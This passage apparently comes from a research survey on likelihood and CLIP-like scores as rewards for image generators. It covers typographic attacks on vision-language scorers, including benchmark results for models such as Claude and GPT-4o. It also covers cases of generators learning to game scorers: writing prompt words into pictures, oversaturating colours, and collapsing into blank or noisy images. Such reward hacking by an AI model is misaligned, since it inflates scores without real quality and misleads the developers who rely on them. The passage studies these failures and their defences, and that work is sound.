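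They then varied complexity alone. Starting from random noise, they replaced each block of pixels with its average colour, using blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels wide, at which point the whole image is one colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of these images resembles a photo of anything.

Serrà and colleagues measured an image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. Across all twelve collections, the correlation between file size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on clothing. The collections ranged from flat colour to pure noise, which makes a strong correlation easier to get, and photos of one kind might show a weaker one. Serrà and colleagues concluded that file size alone would detect foreign images about as well as the likelihood does.

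Why would a model trained on photos end up as something close to a file compressor? Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked inside RealNVP, another flow. Each of its layers splits the pixels into two groups, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard. One group passes through unchanged and feeds a small network, which outputs a shift t and a scale s for every pixel in the other group:

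new value = (old value + t) × exp(s)

The log-likelihood includes the sum of all the s values, so larger s values add to it. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, and the likelihood falls when the final values are far from zero. A large s therefore raises the likelihood overall only where t almost cancels the pixel, which happens when the neighbouring pixels predict it well. In a patch of uniform colour, they predict it almost perfectly.

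Predicting a pixel from its neighbours requires very little knowledge of what the image depicts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained only on clothing easily filled in missing pixels in handwritten digits. When they instead masked the top or bottom half of the image, so that the flow could not rely on neighbouring pixels, early layers learned to encode information about one half in the other, and later layers used it. Narrowing the flow's internal networks partly prevented both behaviours. A narrowed flow trained on clothing correctly rated clothing as more likely than digits, but one trained on faces still rated house numbers as slightly more likely than faces.

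They also prove that the training objective doesn't determine which images outside the training set get high likelihood. For any bounded density and any finite list of such images, another density matches the first on every training image, and so achieves the same training likelihood, but is as high as you like on the listed images. Which one a model ends up near depends on its architecture and on how training proceeds. Flows have the capacity to separate two collections of images, since they can do so when training explicitly lowers the likelihood of one.

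Flows separated image collections much better when they modelled features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on the 1,792 internal features that an image classifier computed for each image. Flows trained on the features of faces or of house numbers separated those images from the other collections almost perfectly. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features gave house numbers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images on average, but their likelihoods overlapped a lot. So the preference for simple images comes at least partly from modelling pixels, and a likelihood over features does not necessarily have it. That likelihood depends, however, on how the network that computes the features responds to unusual images.

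Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern with larger images in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, where they needed a way to recognise rare kinds of image in order to generate them. They tested DenseFlow, a flow with state-of-the-art likelihoods on ImageNet at the time. Real photos had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.4, where lower means more likely. Sketches of the same kinds of object scored 1.2, although sketches are rare in the training data, and paintings and other renditions scored 2.5. The images that Sehwag and colleagues had steered toward rare content scored 2.8, so the model assigned them a higher likelihood than ordinary photos. A diffusion model's own likelihood estimates did no better, correlating poorly on 2,000 real photos with two standard measures of how many similar images surround a given one. Sehwag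 and colleagues switched to a density over a classifier's features, as Kirichenko and colleagues had done.

### Searching for high likelihood in diffusion models

All these tests score images that already exist. A reward also encourages images that nobody has made yet, so it matters what a search for high likelihood turns up. Karczewski and colleagues built a sampler for this purpose. It works in two stages:

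1. Start from pure noise and run the usual random denoising process down to a chosen noise level t. The half-finished image x_t already fixes part of the content.
2. From there, stop adding fresh randomness and follow the equation below until no noise is left.

dy_s = [ f(s) y_s − g²(s) ∇ log p_s(y_s) ] ds

Here s is the current noise level, and f and g are known functions that describe how the forward process shrinks the image and adds noise. The network estimates ∇ log p_s, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. The usual sampler follows the same equation but also adds random noise at every step. That noise keeps samples in the thin shell where typical images lie, and without it the path drifts toward the peak of the density.

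If the data followed a bell curve, the path would end almost exactly at the most probable completion of x_t. For real images, the endpoint is an approximation, so even more probable images may exist than the ones this sampler finds. Following the true peak would take at least 6,000 times as much computation per step on CIFAR-10, and roughly 400,000 times as much for 256 by 256 pixel images.

The approximation produces images far more probable than ordinary samples. On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared its output with 512 ordinary completions of the same half-finished image, at several noise levels, and none of them was more probable. They also ran the sampler on existing models of faces, churches and ImageNet objects. For faces at 256 by 256 pixels, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per dimension and the sampler reached −4.01. (Negative values are possible because a density can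 exceed 1.) Over the whole image, the difference is nearly a million bits.

Whether the result is one of the blank, cartoon-like or blurry images from the previous section depends on when the randomness stops. If it stops early, while the image is still mostly noise, the result tends to be blank. Stopping at moderate noise levels gives a cartoon-like drawing with flat areas of colour, and stopping at low levels gives a blurry photo. Stable Diffusion 2.1 also produced cartoons and blurry images, even though the prompts began with "A photo of" and the model works on compressed codes instead of pixels. The bias toward low detail evidently persists when compression changes the coordinates, which theory alone could not guarantee.

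To check the link with detail, Karczewski and colleagues took 192 test photos of faces and applied seven strengths of blur to each, from none to very strong. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across the resulting 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, which they measured by the size of the compressed PNG file. Part of this correlation comes from the design, because blurring the same photos to seven different degrees widens the range of both quantities together. The blur result doesn't depend on the correlation, and it matters more for using likelihood as a reward, because blurring raised the likelihood every time even though nearly everyone would say it damages a photo.

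Like blurring an image, pasting a grey patch into it can raise its likelihood. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024) observed this with a flow-based model in *D-Flow*, as Karczewski and colleagues recount. The patch destroys part of the content, but it also replaces pixels that were hard to predict with easy ones.

Higher likelihood also goes with less detail among the pictures a generator normally makes, not just among extreme or artificial images like those above. The follow-up paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), shows this with EDM2, a latent diffusion model of ImageNet photos at 512 by 512 pixels, by changing the likelihood of a sample by a controlled amount. One method shrinks or enlarges the random noise from which generation starts. Another alters the denoising equation so that the log-density follows a chosen path, for instance staying at the same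 percentile of the model's usual range throughout. Within that range the pictures remained realistic and kept their subject, but the more probable versions were smoother and the less probable ones had richer texture.

The correlation between negative log-likelihood and PNG size was lower in this study, peaking at 84% for images with a moderate amount of noise added. It was weaker for nearly clean images. If a reward uses denoising errors at only a few noise levels, the choice of levels may therefore affect how closely it tracks detail. Karczewski and colleagues also found that ImageNet classes differ a lot in their typical likelihood, with clearly separate distributions for foxes and whistles. Comparing only images made for the same prompt, as GRPO does, removes most of this difference between subjects but leaves the differences in detail between one picture of a fox and another.

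Images do break down at extremely low densities, so the least probable images are not the best. Guidance may work partly because it avoids such broken images. Moving a poor sample from that region to a higher density improves it, which fits the previous section's case for mild sharpening.

### Attempts to correct the score

Researchers who wanted to detect foreign images proposed several repairs, and each could in principle turn into a reward.

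The typicality test, from the 2019 paper on typicality that the previous section discussed, asks whether a log-likelihood is close to the model's average instead of whether it is high. It flags a batch of M images if

| −(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H |

exceeds a threshold, where H is the model's estimated entropy. This catches flat colours, which are far too probable to be typical. It can't catch foreign images whose likelihoods happen to match those of the training data, as Kirichenko and colleagues point out. With batches of two images, the published test performed worse than guessing at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10.

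Serrà and colleagues tried a version for single images and compared it with a correction of their own. Since bits per dimension and compressed file size are in the same unit, they subtract one from the other:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

L is the file size in bits divided by D. A compressor can be treated as a very general model with p₀(x) = 2^(−file size), so S is a likelihood ratio between this general model and the trained one. S is low when the trained model predicts the image better than the compressor does, and high for images unlike the training data.

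The table gives their results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. Each number is the chance that the method rates a random image from the named collection as more foreign than a random CIFAR-10 image. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means that the method almost always rates the CIFAR-10 image as more foreign.

| Collection | Low likelihood | Distance from average likelihood | Complexity-corrected S |
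|---|---|---|---|
| Flat colours | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Distance from the average fixes the results for flat colours and house numbers but does worse than guessing on faces, whose likelihoods are similar to those of CIFAR-10 photos. The complexity correction does better on every collection where improvement was possible. It is weakest on CIFAR-100, a set of photos very similar to CIFAR-10 but with different categories, where it scored only 0.54 with PixelCNN++. Some categories overlap, so a perfect score isn't possible there. Even so, this is the case in which complexity is about equal and only the content differs, and the corrected score barely separates the two sets.

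How well the correction works also depends heavily on the compressor, so a reward that uses it would need careful checking. With a Glow model trained on clothing, the correction scored 0.997 at separating handwritten digits from clothing when it used FLIF, and 0.493 when it used JPEG2000.

A third method, by Ren and colleagues, trains a second model on randomly corrupted copies of the training images. The second model should learn backgrounds but not objects, and the score is log p(x) − log p_background(x). Serrà and colleagues list its result for house numbers as 0.912, much better than plain likelihood. The method has two settings to tune, and both models have to capture the background equally well. If one model handles some texture better than the other, the difference counts as evidence about the object.

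Ratios seem the most promising of these repairs for a reward, since they subtract the likelihood penalty that detailed images generally incur and so remove the known bias toward blank images. But they were tested on images that nobody had optimised against them. Rewarding a policy with −S would favour any picture that the scorer predicts well and the compressor predicts badly. Good photographs are only one kind of picture that fits this description, so the corrected score still doesn't measure quality.

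### When likelihood is informative

The same models can give useful answers if the comparison is set up well. The clearest case is classification. To classify a picture with a text-to-image diffusion model, one adds noise to it, has the model recover the noise once for each candidate caption, and picks the caption with the lowest error. This estimates the difference

log p(x|c₁) − log p(x|c₂)

Because the picture x is the same in both terms, its texture and background take nearly the same number of bits to encode under either caption. Those bits nearly cancel, leaving mostly the part that depends on the caption.

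Theis and colleagues had already explained why even a poor generator can classify well. Suppose each half of their mixture also predicts a label y for the image. The mixture's prediction is then

α p(y|x) + (1 − α) q(y|x), with α = sigmoid(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99)

On a real photo, ln p(x) exceeds ln q(x) by far more than ln 99 (about 4.6), so α is practically 1 and the predicted label comes almost entirely from the good model, even though most of the samples are noise.

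*LikePhys* (2025) applies a similar idea to video. It gives a video diffusion model pairs of clips that look alike, except that one obeys the laws of physics and the other breaks them, and checks whether the model has a lower denoising error on the valid clip. Because the clips differ, the effect of their complexity on the error doesn't cancel exactly, but the pairs are matched to keep their complexity similar.

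An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose two unrelated clips differ by about 10,000 bits in what it takes to encode their texture and background, and a ball passing through a wall adds 200 bits. The model then rates the plainer clip more likely, even if that is the clip with the impossible event. If the clips instead share a background and their textures differ by only 20 bits, the same model rates the clip with the impossible event less likely, without predicting physics any better.

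This is good evidence that likelihoods contain information about content and even about physical plausibility. Using that information in a reward, however, requires keeping the comparisons matched during training. The pictures in a GRPO group share a prompt but differ in their level of detail, so among 16 pictures of a dog in a park, one with a blurred lawn may score higher than one with a better dog. *LikePhys* chooses both clips in each comparison, but a policy in training generates its own, and it can usually raise their likelihood more easily by removing the background than by getting the physics right.

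Lee and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because it compares the likelihood of the same picture with and without its prompt, but the tendency to exaggerate evidence for the prompt remains.

### From a fixed ranking to a trained policy

These tests indicate fairly clearly how training would begin, but not how far it would move the policy. Among ordinary samples, more probable pictures have less detail, so a policy rewarded for output likelihood should start by simplifying. It is unclear whether this would make the pictures worse at first, because people may well prefer a little less clutter, and none of the tests above measured human preference as the pictures became simpler.

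It is much less certain how far GRPO training would move a policy toward blank images. Karczewski and colleagues' sampler uses the direction of steepest increase in density at every step, so it goes directly to images with higher density than any of 512 ordinary completions. A policy trained with GRPO learns only from images it has already made, so it has to reach a blank image through a series of slightly plainer ones, and training may end before it gets there. But each update changes which images the policy makes, so the best of 512 samples from the original model doesn't limit what the policy can make after thousands of updates.

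The blur test is closer to what happens in training than the foreign-image tests are. A text-to-image generator asked for a dog probably won't produce a house number often enough for training to reinforce it, however high the image's likelihood. It can easily produce a dog with smoother fur on a plainer background. Blurring and loss of texture are a better guide to what training will reinforce because they take only small changes to almost any picture. Kim and Cho's blank images, which came from training on a related score, show that a policy can lose all image detail under some settings.

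## Written words and other shortcuts in image–text scorers

Output likelihood favours plain pictures, while scorers that compare pictures with captions give blank pictures low scores. But many of these scorers give a high score to a picture that contains the right written words, whatever else it shows, and many are barely sensitive to how the words of a caption fit together. Researchers have measured both shortcuts on fixed images, without training a generator against the scorers.

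### A label that outweighs the object

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many individual units inside CLIP responded to one concept in several forms. One became active for photos of spiders, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the printed word "spider". This overlap suggests that CLIP might treat a written word as the object it names. The Decoder reported a case in which CLIP identified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod.

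To see how often such labels work, Goh and colleagues printed short texts on 1,000 ImageNet photos, changing about 7 to 8% of the pixels. Without the text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photos correctly. With the word "trash" added, it classified 95.4% of them as waste containers. With "shark" it classified 62.2% as great white sharks, and with dollar signs it classified 36.4% as piggy banks. Goh and colleagues had searched for texts with a strong effect, so these rates are closer to a worst case than to an average.

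CLIP's mistakes come partly from the captions it has to choose between. If the only options are "an apple" and "an iPod", each describes something in the picture, and CLIP makes fewer mistakes when one option mentions both the apple and the note. Adding a fuller caption doesn't help when CLIP is used as a reward, because the generated image is scored only against its prompt. These results suggest that a picture of the word "iPod" could score well for the prompt "an iPod".

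### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, traced the weakness to web data. They ran a text recogniser over LAION-2B, a collection of nearly two billion captioned web images used to train OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when counting near matches, which allow for misread letters. Images that contain their caption words are typically book covers, posters, advertisements and slides, and they dominated the 5% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores.

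LAION-2B includes only pairs that scored at least 0.28 with OpenAI's original CLIP, so CLIP's successors were trained on data filtered with a model that already favoured written captions. Lin and colleagues also examined CC12M, which was filtered by rules instead of CLIP, and found that 37% of its images contained text and 17% of caption words had a near match in the image. The two collections differ in other ways too, so the CLIP filter may not explain the whole gap.

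Next, they painted over the text in the images and computed the score again with the same caption. As a control, they painted over similar areas in random places.

| What they painted over | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.336 |
| All text | 0.297 |
| Random areas, as a control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words that also appear in the caption | 0.299 |
| Random areas, as a control for the caption words | 0.334 |

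Removing just the caption words lowered the score almost as much as removing all the text. The differences look small, but the words moved a picture from well below 0.322, the average for images that never had any text, to above it. This test is closer to a reward than the apple example is, because the caption stays the same while the picture changes. A generator could make the reverse change by adding the words. However, some images scored higher without their text, for instance when it was an irrelevant watermark.

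Lin and colleagues also scored pictures that showed only a word on a plain background, using that word as the caption. The average score was 0.317 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 with OpenCLIP. These scores are only roughly comparable with those for captioned photos, since a single word is easier to match than a full caption. Still, these pictures are a real counterpart to the card reading "a dog" in the earlier theoretical example.

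Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on subsets of LAION-2B to test whether the captions cause the weakness. With 12 million pairs, a model trained on images without text classified 37.0% of ImageNet photos correctly, compared with 31.4% for a random subset and 12.9% for images that all contained text. They then used subsets of 3 million pairs to separate the effect of text in the images from the effect of captions that repeat it. When every image contained text but no caption repeated any of it, accuracy was 13.2%, about the same as with a random subset of that size. When every caption word also appeared in the image, accuracy was 1.3%. Text in the images did little harm unless the captions repeated it, which lets a model match pairs by reading alone.

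In the same experiments, choosing data by CLIP score favoured the least useful pairs. The pairs whose scores depended most on text had the highest average score, 0.376, but a model trained on them reached only 0.6% accuracy. Pairs that scored higher without their text averaged 0.319, and a model trained on them reached 12.3% accuracy.

Many captions in CLIP's training data repeat text that appears in the image, so that text is strong evidence for the caption, as theory predicts. In that sense the score fits the data, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of what the picture shows.

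### Attention heads that carry written words

CLIP's image encoder is usually a transformer, a network that splits the picture into patches and gathers information from them into one summary vector. It does this with attention heads, each of which draws on some patches more than others. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the heads that carry information about written words.

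Researchers printed a wrong label on photos and trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the label from the summary vector after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. Information about the label was scarce in the first half of the network, then rose sharply, and at the last layer the classifiers identified the label more than 99% of the time.

Hufe and colleagues then ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on the printed area and switched them off in that order. They left a head off only if this improved accuracy on labelled photos, and they stopped before accuracy on ordinary photos dropped by one percentage point. In the smallest model, they switched off 8 of 144 heads. Accuracy rose from 46.9% to 66.8% on labelled photos and from 74.4% to 75.0% on ordinary photos. In the four larger models, they switched off 4.5% to 10.1% of the heads.

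A further test supports a causal role for these heads. When Hufe and colleagues increased the heads' attention to the image patches, the scorer chose the label over the object more often, and when they reduced that attention, it chose the object more often. Words reach the summary largely through a few specialised heads, which explains why removing those heads barely affects object recognition. Accuracy was still lower on labelled photos than on ordinary ones, so some of the label's influence probably reaches the summary in other ways.

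### How widespread the weakness is

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) built the largest test of this kind with real photographs. They took 1,162 photos of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a copy of each photo with the word covered. The model has to choose between the name of the object and the word on the note, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

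Across 99 CLIP-like models, the visible word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table lists some of these models, then larger vision-language models from the same benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L-14-336 | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, trained on LAION-2B | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
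| CLIP ViT-B-32, trained on a small dataset | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The first model in the table does much worse than guessing and follows the note in about two out of three photos. The fourth loses no accuracy, probably because it never learned to read text in images. The average includes several weak models like the fourth, so 26 points understates the problem for the capable models that people would choose as scorers.

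The size of a CLIP-like model made no clear difference, but its training data did. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same architecture, trained on different selections from one pool of web data. With the word visible, the model trained on the unfiltered pool identified 88.7% of the objects, while the one trained on pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP identified 71.2%. This supports the suspicion that filtering by CLIP score passes the weakness on to new models.

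Aesthetic predictors and several preference models use CLIP encoders, so their input features encode words written in the image. They may not reward those words, because training on human ratings could teach them to ignore text or even penalize it. This benchmark doesn't test these models.

### Enciphering the words in a figure

Covering the text in a picture also changes its layout. In *TikZero*, Belouadi, Ilg and colleagues (2025) made the words unreadable but left them in place. Their systems draw scientific figures from captions by writing programs in TikZ, a graphics language. To measure how much of the CLIP score came from copied words, they replaced every letter in a figure with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". They then recomputed the score, using SigLIP features, and divided the new score by the old one.

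| Source of the figures | Score with readable words (× 100) | Score with enciphered words (× 100) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 13.3 | 41.9% |
| TikZero+ | 24.2 | 11.5 | 47.5% |
| AutomaTikZ v2 | 15.8 | 8.0 | 50.8% |
| TikZero | 10.1 | 7.2 | 71.9% |

Human-made figures had a ratio of 50.8%, so roughly half of their score depended on readable words, even though the people who drew them weren't trying to raise a CLIP score. Figures need labels, and labels naturally share words with the caption. A ratio of about 50% is normal for figures, and a generator that reaches it isn't necessarily exploiting the scorer. A much lower ratio suggests that a system copies more of the caption than people do. Belouadi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's result this way.

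A high ratio doesn't indicate quality either. TikZero has the highest ratio in the table and also the lowest score, because it copies few words. It receives the caption only through simulated image features, whereas AutomaTikZ v2 works from the text itself. AutomaTikZ v2 scored 57% higher than TikZero with readable words but only 11% higher with enciphered words, so most of its apparent advantage came from copied text. Human judges also rated the two similarly on how well the figures matched their captions, at −0.18 and −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

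GPT-4o, by contrast, still had the highest score after the enciphering, although copying had inflated its lead. The judges also rated it best, at 0.40 against 0.03 for TikZero+.

The ratio only approximates a share of the score. Cosine similarity has no natural zero point for a worthless picture, and nonsense words may lower the score for reasons other than the lost match with the caption. These problems affect the comparison between human and generated figures less, because they apply to both.

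### Vision-language models as scorers

The vision-language models that produce yes-token scores vary widely in how much they share this weakness, as the table of SCAM results shows. A larger language model usually helped, and GPT-4o lost less than 3 points. However, Llama 3.2 Vision lost more than the much smaller LLaVA 34B. Adding a warning about misleading text to the question made little difference. When Westerhoff and colleagues retrained LLaVA with an image encoder that had resisted written words better on its own, the resulting model was no more robust than the original.

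*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-8B, on 600 images with misleading text from three benchmarks. Average accuracy fell from 88.9% on the clean images to 57.1% with the text. Blurring, rotating or otherwise changing only the look of the text raised accuracy to 64.6%, while removing or changing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%. The models evidently respond mainly to what the words mean. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than these two, and the results for GPT-4o suggest that they would lose less accuracy.

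Lu and colleagues also found that text unrelated to the question had little effect, whether or not it fitted the picture. This is a problem for yes-token scores because the question contains the prompt, so any text that repeats the prompt is relevant.

All these tests measure accuracy, which may miss effects that matter for a reward. Suppose a caption written in the picture raises the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.97. The answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but GRPO's rescaling could turn the difference into a strong preference for pictures with captions. A model that loses only 3 points of accuracy may therefore still be unsafe to use as a scorer. The tests also use text that contradicts the picture, and a strong model may notice the conflict. They don't measure how much a matching caption would add to the score of a picture that is already correct.

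### Word order, relations and counts

The second shortcut is to treat the caption as a "bag of words", registering which words occur but not how they relate. A scorer that does this gives "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" nearly the same score. *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) presents more than 50,000 test cases for relations, attributes and word order. It reports that CLIP and similar models were poor at relations, often attached attributes to the wrong object and were largely insensitive to word order.

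They attribute this to the training task, because the set of words is nearly always enough to pick the right caption from a batch of unrelated ones. A model that ignores word order entirely incurs extra loss only when a caption and a reordered version of it appear in the same batch. It then has to guess between them, which adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If that happened to one caption in 10,000, the average loss would rise by 0.00007 nats, which would put almost no pressure on the model to learn word order. A perfectly trained CLIP would still distinguish the two captions, because they have different probabilities given the picture.

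*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) includes a test that is close to how a reward is used. Each of its 400 items has two captions with the same words in a different order, and one picture for each caption. To pass an item, the scorer must give the matching picture the higher score for both captions. Guessing passes 25% of the items, while people passed 88.5% and CLIP passed 10.5%. A bag-of-words scorer should do worse than guessing because it gives the same picture the higher score for both captions, so it always gets one wrong.

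Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SugarCrepe* that many wrong captions in such benchmarks are implausible or ungrammatical. A language model can often reject them without seeing the image, so a good result doesn't prove that a scorer can recognize relations. *Winoground* avoids most of this problem because each caption is correct for one of the pictures. Lin, Pathak and colleagues reported that their yes-token score, described earlier, handles prompts with relations considerably better than the CLIP score does.

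Counting shows a similar gap. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that distinguish pictures by the number of similar things in them, so CLIP has some information about number. But in *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten*, Paiss, Ephrat and colleagues (2023) describe counting as a well-known weakness of such models. They improved CLIP's counting by training it to reject captions with the wrong number. Yuksekgonul and colleagues similarly got better results on word order by adding reordered captions to the training batches.

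A caption in the picture can raise the score, so training may encourage the generator to add one. But a scorer that ignores relations gives the same reward for a cat on a box and a box on a cat, so training doesn't favor either one. The generator keeps whichever arrangement it already tends to produce, or whichever happens to raise the score in some other way.

### Defences and their costs

One remedy is to filter the training data. Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP model on 100 million LAION-2B pairs whose images had no detected text. It gave pictures of a single word an average score of 0.163, about half that of OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model, but it had only a quarter as many training pairs, so filtering may not explain the whole loss. Filtering also made a related model worse at reading. Its accuracy on questions about written words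 was 13.7%, compared with 15.4% when it was trained on a random selection of data, while its accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

Other defences modify an existing scorer. Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui, adds a learned token before the class name in each caption. Hufe and colleagues remove attention heads instead, and they compared the two methods on three sets of real photos with misleading notes. On one set, the prefix raised accuracy from 50.6% to 82.8%, while removing heads raised it to 60.6%. Removing heads did better on the other two sets. On a test of aircraft types, the prefix lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and removing heads lowered it by 1.7.

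Hufe and colleagues found that a simpler method, blurring any text that a detector finds in the image, did at least as well as removing heads. On photos with printed labels, blurring gave 68.5% accuracy in the smallest model, against 66.8% for removing heads, and 79.6% against 68.8% in one larger model. It changed accuracy on ordinary photos by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, whereas removing heads adds no computation after the initial search. Removing heads may help less in vision-language models, many of which use the individual patches as well as the summary vector.

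To stop written words from misleading vision-language models, Lu and colleagues replace any text in the image that might affect the answer with irrelevant words. They do this twice, using different words each time, and accept a new answer only if both versions produce it. The method corrected 68 to 75% of the errors caused by misleading text and made about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. It needs several model calls per image, which would add a lot of computation to a training run that scores many thousands of images.

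These results don't show how well a defence would work against a generator in training. Hufe and colleagues explain that they couldn't test attacks optimised against their method, because printed text provides no gradient to follow. Reinforcement learning doesn't need that gradient, so a generator that tries many pictures might find lettering that the detector misses and the scorer can still read.

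A scorer should read the words in an image if the prompt asks for a bakery sign with the name spelled correctly. With the attention heads removed, the smallest CLIP model identified 25.0% of the words in an easy reading test, down from 55.5%. A scorer that is given only blurred text can't check spelling. A designer could switch the defence off for prompts that ask for text, or use a separate text reader to check spelling. Some cases would remain unclear, because a street scene or a book cover normally contains words even if the prompt doesn't mention any.

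## Image generators trained on CLIP-like, aesthetic and preference scores

Tests on fixed pictures show what a scorer overrates, but the reward can reinforce such pictures only if the generator produces them during training. Several generators have done this, by writing the prompt's words into the picture, losing photographic style or oversaturating colours. Many of the same runs also made pictures match their prompts better. A rising score can therefore reflect either kind of change, and needs checking against measures not used in training.

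### Words written into the picture

VQGAN+CLIP, an early text-to-image method, leaves the generator unchanged. It starts from an arbitrary image code and adjusts it step by step to raise the CLIP score for the prompt. In *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, Azuma and Matsui (2023) show that for prompts such as "peas", "corn" and "flower", the resulting pictures resembled the objects but also contained the words. When the researchers put their learned defensive token before the word in the prompt, the object remained and the lettering turned into nonsense.

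We can't tell from only a few example pictures how often this happens. The comparison is still informative because only the text side of the score changed, and the legible words disappeared when it did. Some lettering remained, perhaps because images with lettering still scored slightly higher.

VQGAN+CLIP relies on gradients from the scorer, but Black and colleagues found the same exploit with reinforcement learning, which uses only the score. In their experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA briefly described each picture, and the reward measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered. For prompts that specified how many animals to show, Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to write text in the picture that loosely resembled the number. One picture shows eight turtles under the text "sixx ttutttas".

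The generator got the spelling and the count wrong, but the text was close enough for LLaVA to read it as the requested number. A generator can therefore learn a typographic attack by trial and error, without access to the scorer's internals. Black and colleagues don't report how many pictures had such text.

### Drawings, noise and early stopping

Black and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion on the LAION aesthetic predictor, using prompts that named 45 common animals. The output changed from naturalistic pictures to stylised artwork. The predictor's highest-rated training images are mostly artworks, so making pictures look like artwork is a natural way to raise the score. For the prompt "wolf", the mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the predictor had scored 20,000 pictures. Scores also rose for animals outside the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, for everyday objects.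 Whether the change in style counts as reward hacking depends on whether the user wanted photographs or illustrations.

The description-based reward brought a clearer improvement. Before training, the generator never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on this prompt alone would have given it almost no signal. Training on many similar prompts improved results even on the difficult ones. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward did not explicitly favour this style. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may show animals doing human activities mostly in cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. The same drift should appear with other scorers if the training data are the cause, but not if LLaVA is.

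Two of their other rewards used the size of the compressed image file. These are the rewards in this early work closest to output likelihood, because file size and likelihood were strongly correlated in the tests on fixed images. Rewarding small files removed backgrounds and texture, as described earlier. Rewarding large files made the generator add sharp edges and fine noise, and eventually produce noise with no recognisable content. The scorer was accurate, since noise does make large files. But the reward had no term for content, and output likelihood has a similar gap.

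Black and colleagues judged by eye when each model's pictures began to deteriorate, and took their examples from the last version before that point. Good examples from such experiments therefore partly reflect a person's decision about when to stop. In another run, they trained on ImageReward and tracked the aesthetic score as a check. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the score began to drop within 25,000 scored pictures, but not severely.

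According to Hong and colleagues, the 2023 work on DRaFT, which trains image generators directly with a scorer's gradients, found that the generators sometimes lost diversity and developed visual patterns specific to the reward. People can miss the loss of diversity if they judge pictures one at a time, because each may look fine even when they are all similar.

### One generator under four rewards

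In 2026, Hong and colleagues compared four rewards for training Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. They trained versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for about 3,000 steps. The rewards came from HPS, from the object detector Grounding DINO, from a mixture of the two, and from ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. ORM's reward is based on the probability of its yes/no answer token.

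| Reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Object detection, agreement with the prompt | Vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colours |
| Object detector | Object detection | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Yes/no scorer | Its own score | HPS, aesthetic score, image quality | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
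| HPS and detector | Both, moderately | No clear pattern | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

Three further scores, including PickScore and the yes-token score of Lin, Pathak and colleagues, did not rise consistently under any reward. The HPS run's scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, and Hong and colleagues plotted only the steps before the collapse.

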